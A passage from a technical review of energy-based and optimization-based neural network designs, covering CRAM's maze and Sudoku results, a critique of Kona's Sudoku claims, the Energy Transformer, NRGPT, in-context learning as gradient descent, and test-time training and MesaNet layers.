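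CRAM also reached 98% accuracy with only 30 different puzzles, while the EBR needed 700. However, each puzzle in this experiment came with 99 shuffled variants, which reveal much of the structure that CRAM had to learn without them in the main experiment.

### Dead-end pruning in place of path finding

On Maze-Unique, the 18 costs describe a procedure for removing dead ends. The search starts with every open cell marked as part of the path. Each move unmarks the last cell of a dead end, and the search stops when no single change would lower the energy. If the maze has only one path and no loops, the remaining cells are the path.

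Some invented costs show how this works. Suppose switching a cell on costs 1.5, and every pair of neighboring cells that are both on earns back 1. The last cell of a dead end has one neighbor that is on, so switching it off lowers the energy by 0.5. A cell in the middle of the path has two, so switching it off raises the energy by 0.5. The path is therefore a local minimum. But a path with $n$ cells between start and goal has energy

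$$1.5n - (n + 1) = 0.5n - 1$$

while the board with all those cells off has energy 0. For any path with more than two such cells, the empty board is better.

The learned energy has the same flaw. Hoover and colleagues found that the empty board had a lower energy than the solution on every maze they used for development. Pseudolikelihood doesn't prevent this, because it compares the solution only with boards that differ in one cell. A solver that found the lowest-energy board would get these mazes wrong. CRAM gets them right because its search starts from a full board and stops at the first local minimum it reaches.

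CRAM solves every test maze without having learned to connect the start to the goal. Pruning dead ends gives the same answers as path finding on every training maze, so the two can't be told apart from the training data. This also matters for deciding what objective, if any, a learned energy represents.

Maze-Hard distinguishes pruning from finding the shortest path, because its mazes contain loops. Every cell of a loop has at least two neighbors that are on, so pruning leaves the loop in place. Choosing the shorter way around it requires knowing distances to the goal. CRAM solved none of the Maze-Hard test mazes.

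Hoover and colleagues then added a hidden layer with one number per open cell. Each update adds up the numbers of a cell's neighbors, adds 1 if the cell is the goal, and divides the total by a learned constant greater than 4. Since a cell has at most four neighbors, every update shrinks the largest difference between a cell's number and its final value. These final values fall with distance from the goal. Each cell then puts most weight on the neighbor with the largest number. The links from cells to these neighbors form a tree that leads to the goal, and pruning the tree's dead ends leaves a path from the start.

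With this layer and 29 parameters in total, CRAM solved 999 of 1,000 test mazes in each of three runs, after about half a minute of training. Every maze used for development had at least 512 equally short paths, and five of the parameters let CRAM learn which of these the dataset tends to use.

The designers had worked out that distance was missing and built a layer to compute it. When they made a small change to this design, replacing the fixed input at the goal with a learned input for each type of cell, the model failed all 300 attempts. Hoover and colleagues consider it an open problem to learn such hidden quantities without knowing the task in advance.

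### How little the puzzles require

Hoover and colleagues also set CRAM's weights by hand. One distinct nonzero value was enough for Sudoku, one for graph coloring, two for queens and three for Maze-Unique. With these weights, CRAM solved every test puzzle, and on Sudoku the search took 19 times fewer operations than with learned weights. The researchers conclude that a high score on these benchmarks shows only that a model has learned a few rules about pairs of cells. They expect CRAM to do poorly on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which each task has its own rule.

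A general network has a harder learning problem than CRAM because its design doesn't specify that the rules concern pairs of cells, so the benchmarks can still be useful for comparing training methods. But the rules to be learned are equally simple in both cases, so 99.9% accuracy is no evidence of how well a network would do on problems whose rules are complicated or unknown.

ARC-AGI results also need careful interpretation. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the looped model that made Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard popular, attracted attention for its ARC-AGI score. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the benchmark, found that most of the performance came from memorizing solutions to the specific tasks used in the evaluation.

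### Kona and its Sudoku demonstration

In January 2026, Logical Intelligence announced Kona 1.0, an energy-based model intended for industries such as energy and semiconductors. LeCun became the founding chair of the company's technical research board. Eve Bodnia, the company's founder, said Kona showed "the first credible signs of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The company demonstrated Kona publicly in a Sudoku contest against language models.

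Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) gives the results after about a week. Kona solved 96.2% of hard puzzles, in 313 milliseconds on average. The language models together solved 2%, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9%. The company had switched off code execution so that the language models could not write a program to search for the solution. It argues that a model that fails at Sudoku cannot be trusted with industrial control systems.

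Even if that is right, success at Sudoku does not show that a model can be trusted with them. Hoover and colleagues' hand-set energy, which has one distinct weight, solves every puzzle in a very hard test set but encodes nothing about industrial control. The contest also leaves out ordinary solvers, the natural competitors for problems with known constraints. The same objection applies to Pathway, another company, which reports 97.4% on Sudoku-Extreme for its own model and near zero for language models, and presents Sudoku as a clean test of reasoning under constraints.

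Kona, as Logical Intelligence describes it, resembles EBR. According to the company's post *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026), a learned energy scores complete and partial chains of reasoning, and approximate gradients guide edits to them in a continuous internal space. The post does not specify the architecture, training data or loss. The company says Kona learned Sudoku's constraints without solved puzzles, but does not explain how.

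Logical Intelligence's product page, *Kona 1.0*, promises "Certainty, Not Probability" and describes a system that enforces constraints instead of predicting likely outcomes. A learned energy does not provide such certainty by itself, as CRAM's preference for empty mazes shows. For CRAM on Sudoku, readers can at least compare the 810 pairs with the rules. Logical Intelligence has published nothing that allows the same check on Kona, and no technical paper on the model or independent test of it is known.

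The company's later benchmark results are for a different system, its coding agent Aleph. Logical Intelligence (2026) reports that Aleph solved 668 of 672 problems on PutnamBench, a set of formal mathematics problems, and scored 100% on Verina, a test of verified programming. It says Verina's developers confirmed the Verina result. Aleph coordinates Kona, the energy-based model, with language models and other tools, and a proof checker can confirm its answers, so it is unclear from these scores how much Kona contributes.

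## Transformers whose layers descend an energy

An Energy-Based Transformer runs a whole transformer to compute the energy of a candidate prediction, then backpropagates through it to get one refinement step. Other researchers have designed energies whose gradient is a transformer layer. Each layer then performs one refinement step on the token vectors, so the number of steps equals the network's depth.

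### Attention as a step of memory retrieval

This work builds on a result about Hopfield networks, which store memories at energy minima. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, let the stored patterns $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the query $\xi$ be vectors of real numbers, with the energy

$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta x_i^\top \xi} + \tfrac{1}{2}\xi^\top\xi + \text{constant}$$

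The first term is low when the query points in the direction of a stored pattern, and the second keeps the query from growing without limit. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the energy favors the best match. The gradient is $\xi - \sum_i p_i x_i$, where the weights $p_i$ are the softmax of the scores $\beta x_i^\top \xi$. A gradient step of size 1 cancels the old query and leaves

$$\xi_{\text{new}} = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

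Attention does the same calculation. It compares a query with a set of keys, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and returns a weighted average of vectors called values. In the memory network, as Pham notes, the stored patterns serve as both the keys and the values.

Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query is (0.8, 0.2). With $\beta = 5$, the first step gives (0.95, 0.05), and further steps settle at about (0.993, 0.007), close to the first pattern. With $\beta = 1$, the query moves to the average, (0.5, 0.5). Ramsauer and colleagues prove that a single update almost reaches the minimum when the patterns are far enough apart. They wanted this property because a network runs each attention layer only once. The same property means that more steps on this energy would add little.

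The match between Hopfield updates and attention in real transformers is only partial. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) states that it holds for attention with a single head and identity projections, that is, with no learned query, key and value matrices. Repeated descent also requires the stored patterns to stay fixed. In a transformer, the keys are computed from token representations that change at every layer, so a stack of attention layers does not descend a single Hopfield energy.

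### The Energy Transformer

Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, solved this problem with an energy that covers all the tokens at once, including their keys. Their model fills in missing parts of an image. It cuts the image into 196 patches, represents each patch by a token, and repeatedly applies a single block to all of them. With one attention head, the energy is

$$E = -\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{C}\log\sum_{B \neq C} e^{\beta\, k_B^\top q_C} \;-\; \sum_C\sum_\mu G(m_\mu^\top g_C)$$

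where $g_C$ is the normalized vector of token $C$, and $q_C$ and $k_C$ are its query and key. The first term is low when each token's query matches the keys of some other tokens, so that a missing patch fits its surroundings. The second is low when each token resembles some of the learned memories $m_\mu$, which describe what patches usually look like. The gradient of the second term is a feed-forward layer whose output matrix is the transpose of its input matrix.

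The gradient of the first term has two parts, because changing a token changes both its query and its key. The part from the query gives ordinary attention from that token to the others. The part from the key reflects the change in how well the other tokens' queries match it, and ordinary attention has no such term.

Without the extra term, an update can raise the energy. Suppose a token $(u, v)$ has query $(u, v)$ and key $(v, -0.5u)$. Two tokens at (1, 0) that attend to each other have energy 0. If each moves by 0.1 times the other's key, as in ordinary attention, both end up at (1, −0.05) and the energy rises to 0.05. The extra term adds (0, 1) to each update before it is scaled by 0.1, so both tokens move to (1, 0.05) instead and the energy falls to −0.05.

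The Energy Transformer also has no separate value matrix. In ordinary attention, this matrix is learned independently and determines what each token contributes to the others. In the Energy Transformer, token $C$ contributes $W_Q^\top k_C$, where $W_Q$ is the query matrix, because any other choice could push tokens in directions that raise the energy. These restrictions halve the number of parameters in a block. The model also reuses one block, so it has 4.9 million parameters, compared with 86 million for a standard vision transformer of the same width. However, the extra attention term doubles the computation for attention.

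With very small steps, this energy cannot rise, whatever weights training produces, and because it has a lower bound, it must level off. Larger steps can overshoot and raise the energy. An ordinary transformer in effect uses a step size of 1. Hoover and colleagues found that a step size of 0.1 gave a smoother descent and better images.

### What the Energy Transformer achieved

When reconstructing images with about half the patches hidden, the Energy Transformer did slightly worse than an ordinary vision transformer of similar size. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio was 21.5 with 4.3 million parameters, compared with 22.1 for the ordinary model with 5.5 million. It reproduced textures such as fur well but sometimes missed larger structures, such as a dog's eyes. In early steps, the attention term of the energy carried information from visible patches to hidden ones, and in later steps the memory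 term sharpened the result.

The results on graphs were stronger. One task was to find fraudulent reviews and unusual accounts in four networks, with labels for either 1% or 40% of the nodes. The Energy Transformer had the best F1 score in six of these eight settings, usually by a point or less. It also had the best accuracy on seven of eight datasets of molecules and proteins. On one of them, where the task is to classify enzymes, its accuracy was 99.8%, compared with 78.4% for the best earlier method.

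These graph results provide little evidence about whether descending an energy for many steps helps. For fraud detection, the best models took one step on three of the networks and three steps on the largest. For molecules and proteins, Hoover and colleagues stacked four blocks with different weights, so the model took one step on each of four different energies. The success may come from the form of the layer or the way the model encodes the graph, rather than from settling at a minimum.

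Image completion, which uses 12 steps on a single energy, fits the original idea better. *Operator Learning for Reconstructing Flow Fields from Sparse Measurements* (2025) applies the design to a similar problem, filling in a flow field from measurements at a few points.

### NRGPT

The Energy Transformer does not suit text generation. Its extra attention term carries information from later tokens to earlier ones, so the model could copy the next word instead of predicting it. Masking out later tokens breaks the guarantee that the energy falls. Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *NRGPT*, which appeared at ICLR 2026, instead give each token $A$ its own energy $E_A$, which depends only on that token and earlier ones. The update is

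$$x_A \leftarrow x_A - \eta\, \frac{\partial E_A}{\partial g_A}$$

where $x_A$ is the token's vector and $g_A$ its normalized version. The matrix $\eta$, which the paper calls the inference rate, can stretch or turn the step. The extra attention term disappears because a token's own key does not appear in its own energy.

NRGPT changes GPT, the standard design for language models, in three ways. It applies one block repeatedly instead of stacking different layers, runs attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel, and ties the output weights of both to their input weights through $\eta$ so that both updates come from the energy.

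The guarantee is weaker than in the Energy Transformer, because earlier tokens move at the same time and change the energy of later ones. The first token depends on no other token, so its energy falls until it settles. Each later token's energy may rise until all the tokens before it have settled, and is guaranteed to fall only after that.

Even this requires a condition on $\eta$. Let $d$ be the gradient $\partial E_A / \partial g_A$. Once the earlier tokens have settled, a small update changes the energy by approximately

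$$-\frac{1}{r}\, d^\top \Gamma P \eta\, d$$

Here $r$ measures the size of the token's vector, $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of the normalization layer's learned scales, and $P$ removes the part of the step that normalization cancels. If $\eta = c\,\Gamma$ with $c$ positive, the expression becomes $-\tfrac{c}{r}\|P\Gamma d\|^2$, which is never positive. With an arbitrary $\eta$, the update can increase the energy. Without normalization, the condition is looser, and $\eta$ may turn the gradient by up to 90 degrees.

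The condition for normalized tokens severely restricts $\eta$. At a width of 768, a free $\eta$ has 589,824 entries, but the condition leaves only the number $c$, which may vary between steps. Dehmamy and colleagues say that the conditions for gradient descent do not necessarily give the best-performing models. They do not report scores for the same model with and without the restriction, so it is unclear how much the restriction reduces performance. It may also be unnecessary for convergence. Their 100-step model with a free $\eta$ solved every problem in its arithmetic test, and its energies still settled.

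### ListOps and OpenWebText

That arithmetic test was a version of ListOps, which consists of nested operations on lists of numbers. For example, SUM(2, MAX(4, 13, 1), MEDIAN(5, 3, 16)) reduces to 2 + 13 + 5 = 20, which becomes 0 because sums wrap around at 20. NRGPT was compared with a recurrent GPT, which also repeats one block but does not have to follow an energy. The energy made little difference to the model size needed to pass 80% accuracy. The recurrent GPT needed about 23,000 parameters, and two versions of NRGPT needed 24,000 and 30,000.

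OpenWebText, a collection of about 9 billion tokens of web text, is a harder test. The table gives the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on held-out text.

| Model | Loss at equal width | Parameters | Loss at similar size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT | 2.92 | 124 million | 2.93 | 124 million |
| Recurrent GPT | 3.45 | 85 million | 3.08 | 126 million |
| NRGPT | 3.47 | 90 million | 3.30 | 128 million |

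At equal width, the difference between NRGPT and the recurrent GPT is within the variation between training runs. At similar size, NRGPT has a perplexity of 27.1, compared with 21.8 for the recurrent GPT and 18.7 for the ordinary GPT. Repeating one block raises perplexity by 16%, and deriving the update from an energy raises it by a further 25%. Part of the second increase may come from tuning, since NRGPT was more sensitive to its training settings. NRGPT also uses up to twice as much computation per step as a recurrent GPT with the same number of parameters.

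NRGPT scored highest of the three on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with 29.3% compared with 28.0% for the ordinary GPT. Random guessing gives 25%, and Dehmamy and colleagues advise caution about differences between such low scores.

### Running extra layers at test time

An ordinary transformer has different weights in every layer, so there is no natural next layer to add after training. The Energy Transformer and NRGPT repeat the same block, so they can run for any number of steps. Neither paper tests whether running more steps after training improves the answers. Hoover and colleagues chose the Energy Transformer's number of steps for each dataset and kept it fixed. NRGPT's energies settle in runs of 30 and 100 steps, but those models were built with that many steps.

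Running more steps than were used in training changes nothing if the tokens have already settled. Otherwise, it lowers the energy further but may make the answer worse, as with other models trained by unrolling a fixed number of steps. Neither model has a convergence loss like the one EBRs needed for their long searches.

Stopping early on easy inputs is also difficult in NRGPT. A token's energy can fluctuate while earlier tokens are still changing, so neither the energy nor the size of its gradient reliably shows when to stop. Dehmamy and colleagues note that both would work if all earlier tokens were fixed, but the model would then have to process tokens one at a time, which is slower than processing them in parallel.

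### Energies read into ordinary transformers

The Energy Transformer and NRGPT start from an energy and derive a layer from it. Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, work in the opposite direction, looking for an energy that ordinary attention already descends. For a token $z$ and context tokens $h_i$, they propose

$$F(z) = -T\log\sum_i e^{-\|z - W h_i\|^2 / 2T}$$

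where $W$ is the product of the query and key matrices and $T$ is a temperature. This energy is low when $z$ is close to one of the vectors $Wh_i$. They prove that an attention layer takes one gradient step on $F$ if two assumptions hold: $z$ and all the $Wh_i$ have the same length, and the value matrix is a multiple of $W$. The Energy Transformer has the second property by design, but ordinary training does not enforce it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that real value matrices are freer and that each layer has its own weights.

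Without such assumptions, saying that a layer descends some function means little, because any update that moves a token from $z$ to $z'$ is a gradient step of size 1 on $\tfrac{1}{2}\|z - z'\|^2$, with $z'$ held fixed. The claim is informative only if the same function explains the updates from many starting points. This also applies to other interpretations, such as attention as a step of regression on the context.

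This stronger claim can be false for attention. If an update is the gradient of a function, its matrix of derivatives is symmetric. For one attention head with value matrix $V$ and two context tokens that differ by a vector $d$, the matrix of derivatives is proportional to $(Vd)(Wd)^\top$, which is symmetric only if $Vd$ and $Wd$ lie along the same line. This holds in every context only if $V$ is a multiple of $W$, which researchers could check in a trained transformer by comparing the two matrices. Even if it were, each layer would descend a different function, so there might be no single quantity that falls from the first layer to the last.

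An interpreted energy can still lead to new designs. Ren and colleagues added momentum, a standard way to speed up gradient descent by carrying part of the previous steps into the next one. In language models with 30 to 160 million parameters, both of their momentum versions trained faster than standard attention. A version based on an approximation to Newton's method, which uses second derivatives, did worse. The gains from momentum are only weak evidence that ordinary attention descends $F$, because the momentum also ran through the feed-forward layers, for which the theorems provide no energy.

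## Gradient descent inside attention, emergent and built in

Given the text "sea = mer, dog = chien, house =", a language model will probably continue with "maison", although its weights stay fixed. This ability to pick up a task from examples in the input is called in-context learning. One explanation is that attention layers fit a small model to the examples by gradient descent as they process the text. The layers would then be minimizing the fitting error on the context rather than an energy over answers. Researchers have found this optimizer in small transformers whose design did not prescribe it, and have also built it into attention layers.

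### A gradient step written as attention

Suppose the context contains inputs $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, and the task is to predict the answer for a new input $x_q$. A linear model with weights $w$ predicts $w^\top x$, and its fitting error is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2$$

At $w = 0$ the gradient is $-\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one step of size $\eta$ gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for the new input is then

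$$\eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$$

Linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, computes the same prediction. Its keys are the inputs $x_i$, its query is $x_q$, and its values are the answers multiplied by $\eta$. The layer produces the prediction without computing $w$ separately.

With inputs 1 and 2, answers 2 and 4, and $\eta = 0.2$, the step gives the correct slope, $0.2 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 2$, and the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. One step is enough because the curvature of the fitting error is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, so the step multiplies the error by $1 - 0.2 \times 5 = 0$. With inputs 1 and 3 and answers 2 and 6, the curvature is 10, and a step with the same $\eta$ overshoots to a slope of 4. Since $\eta$ is part of the layer's weights, the layer works well only on contexts of the scale it was tuned for.

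A second step of gradient descent has to fit the error left by the first. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) puts each input and its answer into one token and gives weights with which a layer also subtracts from each answer the part that the model already predicts. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first layer reaches a slope of 1, which reduces the answers from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. The second layer fits those and adds 0.5 to the slope, and the third adds 0.25. Each layer halves the remaining error, as a step of gradient descent does.

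The subtraction also matters for identifying the objective. At $w = 0$, the function $-\sum_i y_i\, w^\top x_i$ has the same gradient as the squared error, so a single step from zero is consistent with either objective. Further steps on this other function would take the slope to 2, 3 and beyond, because its gradient does not depend on $w$. Ren and colleagues interpret linear attention as a step on a third function, an energy over the token. We can therefore identify which objective a layer minimizes, if any, from its behavior over several steps, but not from the formula for one layer.

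### What small transformers learned

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that the existence of such weights does not mean training will find them. Von Oswald and colleagues had tested this in 2022 by training a single linear attention layer on random regression problems. Each problem had a newly drawn linear rule and ten examples, each with ten input numbers. The loss was the squared error on one further input.

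The trained layer had the same error as one gradient step with the best step size, and made almost the same predictions. After a simple rescaling, its weights were so close to the constructed ones that the average of the two sets worked equally well. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way, as the overshoot in the example would suggest. When the researchers applied the layer repeatedly, with a damping factor to keep the steps small enough, its error fell along the same curve as that of repeated gradient descent. This supports the view that the layer reduces the squared error, rather than another function that gives the same first step.

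Deeper models did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. They seem to transform the inputs at each layer, replacing each $x$ with $(I - \gamma XX^\top)x$, where $X$ is the matrix of all inputs. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they are largest. If the fitting error has curvatures of 1 and 4 in two directions, $\gamma = 0.1$ changes them to 0.81 and 1.44, so that one step size suits both. With a separate step size and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all, this algorithm predicted the outputs of a five-layer model almost perfectly. But averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the error, so the evidence that deeper models use this algorithm comes from their behavior. The algorithm also matched models with softmax attention and normalization less closely.

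Most of these first experiments helped the network by putting each input and its answer into one token, and all of them helped by training it on the regression task itself. When the input and answer were in separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to copy each pair into one token in its first layer and take the gradient step in its second, though training took about ten times as long.

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, removed the second kind of help by training only on next-token prediction. In their simplest task, a sequence starts from a random vector, and each new vector is the previous one multiplied by a fixed matrix, plus noise. Every sequence has its own random matrix, so the network can't memorize matrices and has to estimate each one from the sequence so far. Least squares is a very good way to do that.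 A single linear attention layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer version, 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200 with almost no loss of accuracy.

The evidence for standard transformers with softmax attention is less direct. Much of it comes from probes, which are simple linear models trained to estimate a quantity from a network's internal activations. A probe could recover the previous token from the first layer's output, which suggests that this layer pairs up neighboring tokens. In deeper layers, probes more accurately recovered both the next token and the reshaped inputs that the proposed algorithm uses. Any network that improves its prediction from layer to layer would produce the next-token result. The result for the reshaped inputs is more specific to the algorithm, although a probe can find information that the network never uses.

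As the context grew, the error of three-layer and seven-layer transformers also fell almost exactly like that of three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm, even though the researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well rather than to imitate the transformers. When the input vectors were large enough, they could also replace any softmax layer after the first with linear attention with little loss in performance. This is evidence against a rival explanation, that the network finds the most similar earlier token and copies what came next, because that method relies on a sharply selective softmax.

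The 2023 networks could also learn ordinary regression problems from a list of inputs and answers, but imperfectly. They had learned to pair every token with its successor, which is correct for the training sequences. In a list $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$, this also pairs $y_1$ with $x_2$, and the network also fits this false example. The inner objective suited the training data but was slightly wrong for regression. This is a harmless instance of a concern in AI safety, that an inner objective can serve the base objective in training but depart from it elsewhere.

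### Whether language models do the same

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that we can infer little about real language models from these results. They write that showing that some transformer can run gradient descent is different from showing that a model trained on natural text does so. The 2023 experiments address part of this objection because they used next-token prediction, as language models do. But every sequence came from a simple dynamical system for which fitting a model by least squares works well, and most text has no such structure.

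Shen and colleagues tested the language model LLaMA-7B on four text classification tasks. They gave it up to eight examples, either in the prompt or as data for fine-tuning by gradient descent, and compared the ten tokens to which each version assigned the highest probability. The lists from prompting and fine-tuning overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning also needed far more data, with accuracy on news topics rising from 42% after eight examples to 69% after 512.

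These results are strong evidence against other researchers' claim that in-context learning works like fine-tuning, which changes the language model's own weights. They are weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' hypothesis of a different process, in which gradient descent fits a small temporary model held in the activations. Shen and colleagues also tried updating only one layer's value matrix, but they acknowledge that they couldn't search every part of the network that might serve as the smaller model.

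Their argument from order has a similar limit. A gradient step on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models' predictions change when the order changes. This rules out exact descent on the whole set. However, a stack of layers in which tokens attend only to earlier tokens would not perform exact descent either, because updates to early examples draw on less data than updates to later ones. The false pairs between neighboring examples also change with the order. Shen and colleagues found LLaMA more sensitive to order than fine-tuning that processes examples one at a time, but that comparison again concerns the model's own weights.

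Shen and colleagues also object that the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMA's size, while LLaMA's actual matrices are much denser. But von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only products of these matrices matter. Multiplying the key and query matrices by the same rotation fills in many of the zeros and leaves every attention score unchanged. The step size $\eta$ is a more serious problem. The curvature is a sum over the examples, so the right $\eta$ shrinks as the number of examples grows, and Shen and colleagues ask how fixed weights could supply it. The deeper models reshape their inputs, which can partly correct for this.

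The French example shows why the results from small models may not apply to language models. Two word pairs don't contain enough information to teach a model the French for "house", so it must have learned the word in training, and the examples only indicate which task to do. The small experiments use new random matrices in every sequence, so the network has no stored answer and has to fit a model to the context. Real prompts probably require both recognizing familiar tasks and learning new ones. The experiments so far establish that small transformers can perform gradient descent on nearly linear problems, but they don't show how much of a language model's in-context learning works this way.

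### Layers that train a small model as they read

Designers can build the fitting procedure into a model, whether or not language models learn it by themselves, and they have a practical reason to try. Ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. A recurrent network instead summarizes the text in a fixed-size state, but the summary can lose information.

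Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, make the state a small model with weights $W$ that keeps training as the network processes a text. For each token vector $x_t$, their test-time training layer takes a gradient step on

$$\ell(W; x_t) = \|f(\theta_K x_t; W) - \theta_V x_t\|^2$$

and then outputs $f(\theta_Q x_t; W)$, where $f$ is the small model. Ordinary training learns the matrices $\theta_K$, $\theta_V$ and $\theta_Q$, and these determine what the small model has to predict from what. They then stay fixed while $W$ changes with every text. The designers thus supply the optimizer and the squared error, and training chooses the rest of the objective. Training has to pass the next-token loss back through the inner gradient steps, so it needs derivatives of derivatives, as it does for Energy-Based Transformers.

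If $f$ is linear, $W$ starts at zero and every gradient is taken at that starting point, the layer is exactly linear attention. The advantage comes from computing gradients at the updated weights. Suppose the earlier examples, with inputs 1 and 2 and answers 2 and 4, appear twice in the context. The correct slope is 2. With $\eta = 0.2$, linear attention counts the examples twice and reaches a slope of 4. Updating after every example, with the gradient of half the squared error, gives slopes of 0.4, 1.68, 1.74 and 1.95, because each step corrects only the current model's remaining error.

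Steps like these have to run one after another, which is slow on chips built for parallel work. Sun and colleagues compromise by computing the gradients for 16 tokens at once, so a text of 2,048 tokens gets 128 successive steps. In a model with 125 million parameters, taking 128 steps instead of one lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest improvement of any single part of the design. This is direct evidence that repeated optimization inside a layer helps with language, at least at that size.

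With up to 1.3 billion parameters and contexts of about 2,000 tokens, models with a linear inner model performed about as well as a transformer and Mamba, a popular recurrent network, for the same training compute. At about 8,000 tokens, they did better than Mamba. On books, Mamba stopped benefiting from more context after about 16,000 tokens, while the test-time training models kept improving up to 32,000, the longest context tested. A two-layer inner network made better use of long texts than a linear one, but it ran much more slowly than its operation count would suggest because it moves so much data in and out of memory. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the benefits of larger inner models outweigh this slowdown.

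### Layers that solve for the best fit

The mesa-layer, which von Oswald and colleagues introduced in 2023 alongside their analysis of trained transformers, goes straight to the best linear fit. For keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, it finds the matrix $\Phi$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \|v_i - \Phi k_i\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\|\Phi\|^2$$

and outputs $\Phi q$ for the query $q$. The second term keeps the entries of $\Phi$ small. On the synthetic sequences, a network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer was more accurate than seven-layer transformers. The researchers take this as further support for their hypothesis, since deeper transformers came closer and closer to the accuracy of the exact solution. It shows that least squares suits these tasks, but other algorithms could approach the same accuracy.

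This first version had to process tokens one at a time in training. It also could not gradually discount old tokens without making its calculations unstable. At about 400 million parameters, it trained roughly ten times more slowly than its successor and had about 23% higher perplexity.

*MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces the successor. The new layer keeps two running sums: $G$ adds up the products $v k^\top$ of each token's value and key, and $H$ adds up the products $k k^\top$ of each key with itself. Before adding a new token, the layer can shrink both sums to discount earlier tokens, and it can also reduce the new token's weight. Its output is $G (H + \Lambda)^{-1} q$, where the learned diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ acts as the penalty. Leaving out the inverse gives linear attention with forgetting. In the earlier example with inputs 1 and 3 and answers 2 and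 6, where a fixed step size overshot to 4, the sums are $G = 20$ and $H = 10$. Dividing $G$ by $H$ gives the correct slope of 2, apart from the small effect of the penalty, whatever the scale or number of the examples.

The layer solves the equations $(H + \Lambda)p = q$ for $p$ with the conjugate gradient method, without computing the inverse explicitly. This method descends a quadratic function but chooses each direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. In the valley with curvatures 1 and 100, where gradient descent needed 231 steps to remove 99% of the error, conjugate gradient reaches the minimum in two. Most of the computation in each step has the same form as linear attention, so existing fast code can run it for many tokens in parallel.

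### Matching solver steps to the input

The number of steps the solver needs depends on the shape of the bowl, which varies with the text. In trained MesaNets, almost every layer had one or two attention heads whose equations became harder to solve as the text grew longer. The other heads needed few steps throughout. Stopping each solver once its error fell below a threshold took about nine steps on average and matched the language-modeling performance of running 30 steps in every head. Reducing the steps equally in every head made predictions worse, especially late in the text.

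This is adaptive computation in a billion-parameter language model, which is much larger than the Energy-Based Reasoners that stopped early on easy puzzles. But the solver adapts to how hard a set of linear equations is to solve, not to how much reasoning a prompt requires.

### Results and costs of MesaNet

Von Oswald and colleagues compared MesaNet with other billion-parameter models trained on the same 50 billion tokens and identical except for the layer that moves information between tokens. The closest recurrent competitor was Gated DeltaNet, which takes one gradient step per token on the newest key and value and can also discard stored information. MesaNet had a perplexity of 11.49 on Wikipedia text, compared with 11.58 for Gated DeltaNet and 12.23 for Mamba2, a later version of Mamba. Its average perplexity across several collections of text matched that of an ordinary transformer.

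Within that average, MesaNet predicted tokens better than the transformer over roughly the first 500 positions and worse later, where there is more context to remember. The table shows percentage scores on tasks that depend on the context. The sliding-window transformer attends only to the most recent 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Reasoning that benefits from longer context | Recalling facts from the context | Unscrambling words after 100 examples |
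|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Sliding-window transformer | 45.7 | 40.8 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary transformer | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

Solving for the best fit brings a small gain over single gradient steps, most clearly in recall. MesaNet still trails the ordinary transformer by more than ten points on that task, and a better solver couldn't change this, because a linear map on keys of 128 numbers, the size used in the speed tests, can reproduce at most 128 arbitrary key-value pairs exactly. An ordinary transformer keeps every key and value. The good results on word puzzles fit the idea that the layer learns from examples, but all the scores there are low, and MesaNet did worse than the transformer at learning to translate from examples.

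The sliding-window transformer complicates the case for the whole approach because it solves no fitting problem, yet it scored slightly higher than MesaNet on reasoning and nearly as high on recall. On texts of up to 32,000 tokens, 16 times the training length, its perplexity was competitive with MesaNet's and better on some collections. Von Oswald and colleagues included it as a control for this reason, and they caution that perplexity may not distinguish a model that uses distant context from one that uses only recent text.

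With 30 solver steps, a MesaNet layer needs nearly 30 times as many arithmetic operations as a DeltaNet layer. MesaNet still generated text about as fast as other recurrent models, because the speed of generating one token at a time depends mostly on how fast a chip can move data. Its developers nonetheless consider the extra computation its biggest shortcoming. They suggest starting each solver from the previous token's solution, since the heads that need the most steps often forget almost nothing, and their equations change little between tokens.

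## Planning against a learned cost in latent world models

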